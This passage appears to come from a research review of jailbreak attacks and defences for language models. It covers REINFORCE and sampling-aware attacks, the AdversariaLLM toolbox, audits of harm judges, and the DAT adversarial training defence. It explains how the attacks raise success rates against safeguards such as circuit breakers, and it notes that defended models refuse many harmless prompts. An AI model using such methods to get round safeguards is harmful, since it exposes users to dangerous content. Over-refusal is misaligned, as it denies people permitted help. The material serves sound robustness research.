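Scholten and colleagues applied this to the Llama 2 model that had supposedly unlearned Harry Potter. Greedy generation suggested that the unlearning had worked, but with random sampling, the upper limit on the probability of a leak was above 10% for 38% of the questions. They also sampled answers to 100 harmful requests from three models and found that the average answer was more toxic than the greedy one.

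To improve unlearning, Scholten and colleagues trained the model to vary its answers less on the topics it should forget, while keeping the variety elsewhere. This removes the occasional sampled answer that reveals what the model should have forgotten, but a model that always gives the same wrong answer may still contain the right one. They also say they studied only fixed inputs, so their work doesn't show what happens when someone attacks the model.

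*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, led by Geisler and presented at ICML in 2025, uses the distribution of a model's answers in the attack itself. Geisler and colleagues show an attack on Google's Gemma that gave the usual agreeable opening a probability above 60%, but the model then continued harmlessly. Their own attack instead aims to maximise the expected harmfulness over all the answers the model might write. To estimate this, it collects a few answers, has a judge score them, and changes the prompt so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. With a well-calibrated judge, this maximises the probability of a harmful answer.

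On 200 HarmBench requests, the new objective raised GCG's success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B. Against Llama 3 with circuit breakers, the rate rose from 2% to 23%. The abstract's 50% figure for this defence covers only requests on which an attack had already broken the undefended model, and the attack started from the harmful answers that model had given.

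Sampling alone contributed little to these gains. When Geisler and colleagues added a random answer to the usual objective, the success rate on Llama 3 stayed at about 35%. Adding a harmful answer that the model had already given during the attack raised it to 56%, and adding the model's current greedy answer raised it to 73%. The attack seems to work better mainly because it adapts to what each model tends to say. At the end, they scored only one greedy answer per prompt, which they list as a limitation. They thank Beyer and Schwinn for feedback.

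### Spending the budget on answers

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, combined the two ideas by attacking a model and also drawing many answers from it. More answers always give the attacker more chances, so a fair comparison has to include their cost. If an attack takes T optimisation steps and then draws N answers, the budget B limits it to

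T × (cost of a step) + N × (cost of an answer) ≤ B.

Sampling answers takes very little computation. One GCG step takes as much as sampling 92 answers of 256 tokens, and one step of the REINFORCE version takes as much as sampling 392. An attacker who gives up 5 of 250 GCG steps can therefore sample 460 answers. GCG usually samples only one answer, which accounts for less than 0.01% of its computation.

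Beyer and colleagues ran five attacks (GCG, its REINFORCE version, AutoDAN, PAIR and BEAST, which searches for fluent additions to the prompt) on four open-weight models, using the first 100 HarmBench requests. They kept every intermediate prompt and drew many answers from each, more than 5 billion tokens in total. They could then calculate how well the attacks would have done with different splits of computation between refining the prompt and drawing answers. With the same total computation, drawing more answers raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. Matching the harm done by the standard attack took the least computation with 100 to 200 answers, up to 100 times less than the standard attack used. For higher levels of harm, the best number of answers was usually close to 500, the most they tried, so the real optimum may be higher. It made little difference whether the attack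 drew all its answers at the end or spread them over the steps.

The next table shows success rates in per cent for one answer and for 50. The version of Llama 2 in the last row had extra training to return to refusing even after it starts complying.

| Model | GCG, 1 answer | GCG, 50 answers | REINFORCE-GCG, 1 answer | REINFORCE-GCG, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25 | 73 | 37 | 84 |
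| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 65 | 37 | 68 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3 | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| Llama 2 7B with extra training | 6 | 37 | 12 | 54 |

These rates come from the StrongREJECT judge. Two people checked 400 of its positive verdicts and agreed with only 54% to 59% of them.

Beyer and colleagues point out that Gemma looks more robust than Llama 3.1 when GCG draws one answer and less robust when it draws 50. This example is weak by the standards of their own position paper, because neither gap is statistically significant on 100 requests (p is about 0.27 and 0.22). The REINFORCE results are better evidence that a test with one answer per prompt can miss a real difference between models. The two models tie at 37% with one answer and are 16 points apart with 50, a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

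The REINFORCE attack was much less successful here than in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. Against circuit breakers, its success rate was 4% with one answer, compared with 23% in the original. Beyer and colleagues used half as many steps, fewer requests and a different judge, and the results don't show which of these mattered most. In the original, the judge that guided the attack came from the same benchmark as the one that scored it, so some of the difference may reflect answers that suited that judge.

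When Beyer and colleagues drew just one random answer, it was no more harmful than the greedy one. The success rates were 14.1% for random answers and 16.4% for greedy ones, a difference that is not quite significant. Scholten and colleagues had found random answers more toxic on average. The discrepancy may arise because they tested models that were not under attack, whereas most attacks are designed to make the model's most probable answer harmful. The gains in the table come from drawing many answers, so replacing the greedy answer with one random answer would not reproduce them.

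### What optimisation changes

The stored prompts also show how an attack's effect changes as it runs. The answers fall roughly into three groups: refusals, compliant answers that are useless or off-topic, and harmful answers. GCG's optimisation mostly reduces the number of refusals. Among the compliant answers, the harmful share barely changes for most models. GCG aims only for an agreeable opening, which could explain this, but the REINFORCE version behaves the same way even though its objective rewards harmful answers. Beyer and colleagues suspected the cause was a mismatch between the judge used in the attack and the one used for scoring, but using the same judge for both gave a similar result, and they have no other explanation.

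Several attacks hardly improved their prompts. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR improved theirs consistently. AutoDAN starts from handwritten templates that already work very well on Gemma and Llama 3.1, which leaves little to improve. When an attack tries a new prompt at every step, its success rate may therefore rise largely because it makes more attempts.

Even without an attack, Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 12% of requests when asked once and to 46% when asked 50 times. Repeated sampling may also help with the problem of direct prompting in *Fast Proxies*, where the scores of robust models cluster near zero. A researcher with no more requests to test could sample more answers to each one.

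Beyer and colleagues used the same reasoning to design a new objective, which makes the model as uncertain as possible about its first token. This reverses the remedy Scholten and colleagues proposed for unlearning. Because the objective prescribes no opening, it isn't biased against models that have learned to avoid the standard phrase. In a separate comparison on Llama 3.1, it succeeded on 84% of requests with 50 answers, against 79% for the usual objective. With one answer, the customary test, it succeeded on 29%, against 37%, so a researcher who tested it that way would probably have discarded it. It also did worse than the usual objective against circuit breakers.

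All four models have fewer than 10 billion parameters and come from the Gemma and Llama families. The saving is measured in arithmetic operations, and a similar saving in time requires software that generates many answers efficiently in parallel. TUM's project page for the paper still listed the code as "Published soon" in August 2026, although the group's public toolbox can run attacks with repeated sampling.

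### A shared toolbox

Beyer wrote the paper on that toolbox, *AdversariaLLM*, with Jonas Dornbusch, Jakob Steimle, Moritz Ladenburger, Schwinn and Günnemann. The toolbox contains twelve attacks and corrects several errors in existing software.

One correction in *AdversariaLLM* removes attacks that cannot be entered as typed text. If a request ends in "book" and the attack adds the token "s", the chatbot may convert the typed word "books" into a single token, so the model never receives the sequence that worked in the experiment. Older programs check only the added part, so they miss such mergers at its edges. *AdversariaLLM* converts the whole conversation to text and back to tokens, and rejects any sequence that changes.

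This stricter check caught additional sequences in 94% of 3,000 GCG runs, but the share of rejected sequences rose only from 54.7% to 56.4%. In the worst cases, up to 15% of the sequences that had passed the older check were impossible to type. An earlier result changes only if its successful prompt was one of these sequences.

The check and other corrections to token handling together raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models. A stricter check alone should lower an attack's success rate, so the increase probably comes from the other corrections, which include a fix for the blank-space error from the position paper.

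The toolbox also records how many queries and arithmetic operations each attack uses and how long it takes. It counts the computation used for finding a prompt separately from that used for sampling answers, as the comparison in the sampling paper requires. It saves the exact tokens the model received at each step because some chat templates insert the current date, which changes the input from day to day.

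The toolbox also corrects a problem with batches. Researchers usually save time by having a model answer several prompts at once, but when the prompts differ in length, the standard software can produce different answers than the model would give to each prompt alone. With greedy generation, the answers should be practically identical. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard function reproduced the first 256 tokens exactly in 19% of cases, compared with 71% for the toolbox's version.

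A second test, on six models, counted how many tokens matched before the answers diverged. The average rose from 22 with the standard function to about 55 with the new one. For R2D2, the adversarially trained model used as a baseline for CAT, the answers usually diverged at the first token with the standard function, but matched for 110 tokens on average with the new one. On Phi-3-mini the new function did slightly worse than the old. The two tests can't have used the same set-up, since 71% exact matches would imply an average of at least 182 matching tokens for Llama 3.1, and the second test found 53. The improvement is clear on most models, but its size is uncertain.

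The group publishes *JudgeZoo*, a separate package for judging, under its LLM-QC account. The package offered 13 judges at its release and listed 14 by May 2026, and its software citation lists Beyer as the only author. All the judges return a score between 0 and 1, and the program warns users whose settings differ from those of the original paper. The package makes it easy to follow the advice to report results from more than one judge, but it doesn't help researchers decide which judge to believe when they disagree.

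The abstract of the *AdversariaLLM* paper mentions seven datasets, but the main text mentions six. By June 2026 the project's documentation listed eight, including a general-knowledge test for checking whether a defence has made a model less useful. The project still had no numbered releases then, so researchers who want others to be able to repeat their work need to record the exact version of the code they used.

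Beyer and his co-authors state that results can still vary between machines, that the toolbox is mainly for open-weight models, and that it could not test defences added around a model, such as a filter that blocks harmful answers. They have since made it possible to run eight of the attacks, but not GCG, against a model with such a defence.

The documentation lists five papers that used the toolbox. Beyer led three, Xhonneux led one, and David Lüdke, another member of the Munich group, led the fifth. The list shows that the group relies on its own software, but not whether other researchers have adopted it.

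## An audit of the judges and a new defence, 2026

Beyer's position paper compared two judges and found that they disagreed, but did not show which one was wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, presented at ICML in 2026, compares judges' verdicts with human labels. Schwinn, Moritz Ladenburger, Beyer, Mehrnaz Mofakhami, Gidel and Günnemann labelled 2,370 answers themselves and obtained another 4,272 labels through Labelbox, a commercial labelling service.

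Developers usually test a judge on a fixed collection of answers, where it tends to agree well with people. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues suspected that this agreement would not hold for answers produced under attack, because an attack can distort a model's output, every model has its own style, and some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than others.

They used 100 HarmBench requests and four open-weight models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. The five attacks were GCG, its REINFORCE version, PAIR, plain requests with many sampled answers, and Best-of-N (BoN), which sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request. The attacks differ in how much they depend on a judge. The REINFORCE version optimises a judge's score directly, while BoN gives the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake.

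Most answers in such tests are refusals, so to save effort the researchers collected labels only for answers that the StrongREJECT judge scored above 0.5 on its scale from 0 to 1. Human raters scored these answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The raters assessed whether the model tried to comply, so malicious code counted even if it wouldn't run. The researchers reviewed 90 of the labelling assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

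The preprint gives 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones but swaps their percentages, listing 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless. The counts are almost certainly right, because the paper also says that the number of answers falls from each rating to the next, so the harmful ratings, 3 to 5, can make up at most 60% of the total. The abstract of the ICML version repeats the total of 6,642 without the split.

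StrongREJECT's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful, was therefore about 22% in this sample. In Beyer's sampling paper, people had agreed with 54% to 59% of its positive verdicts. The two samples contain different mixtures of attacks and models, so neither figure is the judge's general precision.

### Near chance, on hard cases

The researchers tested four other judges, HarmBench's classifier, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3, on 2,746 of the labelled answers. They chose the answers so that half were harmful for every combination of attack and model, which means guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The preprint gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in the text and 53% in a caption. On answers to plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama and 58% for the larger Gemma.

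Changing the score at which a judge calls an answer harmful would not have solved the problem. When JailJudge scored Llama's answers, the probability that a random harmful answer scored higher than a random harmless one was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The comparison with a coin holds only for these answers. StrongREJECT had already flagged all of them, so the sample left out the clear refusals that judges recognise easily. If StrongREJECT flagged one answer in ten, and another judge judged 55% of the flagged answers and 99% of the rest correctly, that judge's overall accuracy would be about 95%.

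Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested HarmBench's classifier on 596 labelled answers from the benchmark's own validation set. The classifier identified 97.4% of the harmful answers, with a precision of 83.5%. This result probably overstates the classifier's accuracy under less familiar conditions, while the audit's selection of answers makes judges look worse than they are on an ordinary mixture.

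For attack success rates, though, the hard cases matter most, because every recorded success is an answer that a judge flagged. If harmful answers are rare, a judge can classify 95% of all answers correctly and still report far too many successes. Because of the selection, nobody labelled the harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed, so the audit can't show how often judges make a model look too safe.

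In *Judge Reliability Harness*, researchers at RAND tested four judges on four benchmarks and found that none was reliable on all of them. Changes in formatting or length were enough to cause errors.

The human ratings also showed no consistent rise in harmfulness as an attack optimised its prompt. This only weakly supports Beyer's earlier finding that optimisation mostly reduces refusals, because the StrongREJECT filter had already removed most of the refusals.

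### How sampling multiplies false positives

As Beyer's position paper had warned, every extra answer gives a judge another chance to err. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers, independently each time, the probability of at least one false positive among n of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false positive among 50 answers is 39.5%. With BoN's 10,000 attempts, a rate of 0.01% would produce at least one false positive for 63% of requests.

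Some of the gains in Beyer's sampling paper, which relied on StrongREJECT's verdicts, are therefore probably spurious.

To correct for this, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision. In their main example, BoN then falls from the most successful attack to the least. But this correction assumes each success depends on a single flagged answer, while an attack that samples thousands of answers may have many flagged ones for the same request.

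A later paper from the Munich group, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, takes this into account. If a judge flags K answers to a request and its precision is p, the probability that at least one is harmful is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With a precision of 22%, the probability that at least one flag is correct is 22% for one flagged answer and 92% for ten. This is also why the audit recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. But the formula assumes that errors are independent. If a judge systematically misclassifies answers on a topic, all ten verdicts may be wrong for the same reason.

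### Why more judges do not solve the problem

In 2025, Beyer and colleagues had advised researchers to report results from more than one judge. To find out whether agreement between judges is a sign that they are right, the audit uses a concordance score,

S = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is now the share of judges that call an answer harmful. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split about 0.19 and an even split 0. For several requests the average score was close to 1, yet the judges consistently disagreed with the human labels. Averaging the judges' scores didn't bring them clearly into line with human ratings either.

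The judges seem to share weaknesses. When three of the judges all misjudged an answer, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time. If their errors were independent, it should have been right about as often as usual.

Using several judges, as advised in 2025, can still reveal that a conclusion depends on the choice of judge. But judges that agree may all be wrong, so this advice offers less protection than it seemed to. The same applies to the rule in *Fast Proxies* that an answer counted as harmful only if two judges agreed. The other 2025 recommendation, to check about 100 answers by hand, now looks more important.

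The researchers also released two datasets. One, JudgeStressTest, contains 971 answers on which at most one of the four judges agreed with the human label. Developers can use it to test new judges. Some of the human labels may be wrong, since an answer with a wrong label is more likely to meet the criterion.

ReliableBench consists of the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. Their accuracy may be lower on new answers because the researchers selected the requests using the same labels. With only 41 requests, the measured success rate of an attack that succeeds half the time is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. Beyer's position paper had criticised tests with 40 requests for this reason. ReliableBench reduces judging errors but increases sampling noise, so it is suited to detecting large differences between methods.

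### Training on prompts from a diffusion model

The audit did not cover models with special defences. The group published a new defence in February 2026, without Beyer as an author. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) start by observing that adversarially trained models can resist an elaborate attack and still answer a harmful request written in the past tense or in another language. CAT looks for the worst perturbation around each training prompt, but the prompts cover only a few of the ways someone could phrase a request.

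Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), gets more varied prompts from a diffusion language model. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text at any position, so given a harmful reply, it can propose prompts that might have led to it. An ordinary language model writes from left to right and can't easily work backwards from a reply. David Lüdke and colleagues had used diffusion language models this way in 2025 for an attack called Inpainting.

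Hu and colleagues generate many prompts for each harmful request in HarmBench's training set, keep the 16 that work best on the model they want to protect, and apply CAT to them. For a harmful reply y and a generated prompt x, training lowers the average of

max over δ of [log p(y | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ)] + λD.

As in CAT, δ is the perturbation of the embeddings. D measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary conversations have moved from those of the original model, and λ is the weight given to D. Hu and colleagues also removed CAT's loss thresholds and set the limit on the size of the perturbation so high that only the number of attack steps matters. They made the same changes to the version of CAT they compared with DAT.

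They prove that training on generated prompts can replace training on real ones if the two are similar enough. Let d be the average distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap, and let M be the largest absolute value of the loss. The expected losses on generated and real prompts then differ by at most 2Md. The paper doesn't estimate d, and the loss is unbounded unless someone caps it, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the trained models.

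The experiments are better evidence that the choice of prompts matters. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of generated prompts per request from 1 to 16, Inpainting's success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 54% to 22%. With the 16 least effective prompts out of 1,000, the rate was 61%, higher than with one good prompt.

### What DAT gains and what it costs

Hu and colleagues drew on Beyer's work for their testing. They chose which models to test fully with low-compute proxies like those in *Fast Proxies*, and ran the attacks with AdversariaLLM. They used 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another public benchmark. The comparison includes *MixAT*, a 2025 defence that trains on text attacks as well as perturbed vectors. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B in per cent. "Any attack" is the share of requests for which at least one of the five attacks succeeded.

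| Training | GCG | PAIR | BoN | Plain requests, sampled | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts without perturbations | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

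DAT lowers the worst-case attack success rate to 36%, compared with 88% for CAT and 77% for MixAT, and these gaps are too large to be due to chance. Both parts of the method contribute. The generated prompts alone protect against Inpainting but not BoN, while CAT alone protects against BoN but not Inpainting.

But most of the gain is on Inpainting, the attack that also supplied the training prompts. For the other four attacks on Llama, the table implies a worst-case rate of 13% to 17% for CAT, 8% to 18% for DAT and 4% to 10% for MixAT. The lower figure in each range assumes that the attacks succeed on the same requests as far as possible, and the higher figure assumes that they succeed on different requests. These ranges give no clear evidence that DAT is better than CAT on Llama. On Qwen2.5 14B, DAT does better than CAT on the same four attacks, with 5% to 8% against at least 14%, but MixAT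 does as well as DAT, with 5% to 7%.

Resistance to Inpainting is still valuable, since that attack broke every earlier defence in the comparison. DAT also had to generalise to some extent, because the training and test requests came from different benchmarks. But Hu and colleagues motivated the method with past-tense and translated requests, and their main tests include neither. Such requests would better test whether DAT has closed the gap they describe.

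The comparison with CAT is also less even than it looks. Hu and colleagues say they tuned the settings on CAT and transferred them to DAT, but the settings they list for the two differ. On Llama, CAT had twice DAT's learning rate and about half its weight on preserving ordinary behaviour.

The last column of the table comes from XSTest, which has 250 prompts. On Llama, DAT and CAT each answered 116, while the original model answered 165. On Qwen, the original answered 187, CAT 136, DAT 116 and MixAT 97. DAT's extra refusals compared with CAT on Qwen could be chance (p is about 0.07), but DAT clearly refuses more often than the original models, turning down more than half of the prompts on both Llama and Qwen.

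Developers can weaken the training to reduce over-refusal. When DAT was weakened enough to stay nearly as helpful as the original model, it was about as robust to Inpainting as the earlier methods, which refused more. A developer who cannot accept many refusals would therefore get much less protection than the 36% suggests.

### Results that depend on StrongREJECT

Hu and colleagues used StrongREJECT both to select training prompts and to score the final tests, with the audit's threshold of 0.5. Three of the five attacks produced about 1,000 answers per request, and an attack counted as successful if the judge flagged even one answer. If the judge had wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless answers, each independently of the others, these three attacks would have been scored as successful on about 63% of requests even against a completely safe model.

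The results for CAT show that the false-positive rate varies. Under BoN and repeated plain requests, the CAT model gave 200,000 answers, and StrongREJECT flagged none of them. It evidently classifies this model's refusals very reliably. False positives must come mainly from other kinds of answer, such as harmless answers that engage with the request. An attack that produces many such answers will look stronger than it is, and a model that gives them will look less safe than one that refuses outright.

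It isn't known how many of Inpainting's successes were of this kind. In a paper that first appeared in June 2026, also without Beyer as an author, Limbach and colleagues ran the attack on the same 100 requests but raised the StrongREJECT threshold to 0.8 because of the audit. At that threshold, Inpainting succeeded on 55% of requests against the original Llama 3 8B, down from 98% in the DAT paper, and on 16% against CAT, down from 88%.

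The stricter threshold is only one possible reason. Limbach and colleagues also used shorter prompts and half as many attempts, and they had found and fixed a bug in the original attack code. It is unclear whether this bug affected the DAT results. They did not test DAT, but if CAT fails on only 16% of requests under the new conditions, DAT can't beat it by more than 16 percentage points on this attack. CAT is still far from secure, since their own new attack succeeded on 53% of held-out requests.

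Limbach and colleagues also propose a measure that averages the expected success rate over all thresholds and all numbers of attempts. If four answers to a request score 0.51, 0, 0 and 0, the usual measure with a threshold of 0.5 counts this as a complete success, just as if all four had scored 0.99. The new measure gives 0.32 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. It makes better use of the judge's scores, but errors in those scores still affect it.

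A higher threshold doesn't remove the need for human labels either. One of the paper's authors labelled a sample of answers that had scored above 0.8, without knowing which attack or defence had produced them. The automated success rate was still up to 213% too high, about three times the corrected rate. The correction was especially large for the model with circuit breakers, so judge errors can distort comparisons between defences as well as overall success rates. Hu and colleagues report no human labels for DAT, and the audit's precision figures can't substitute for them because they come from models without such defences.
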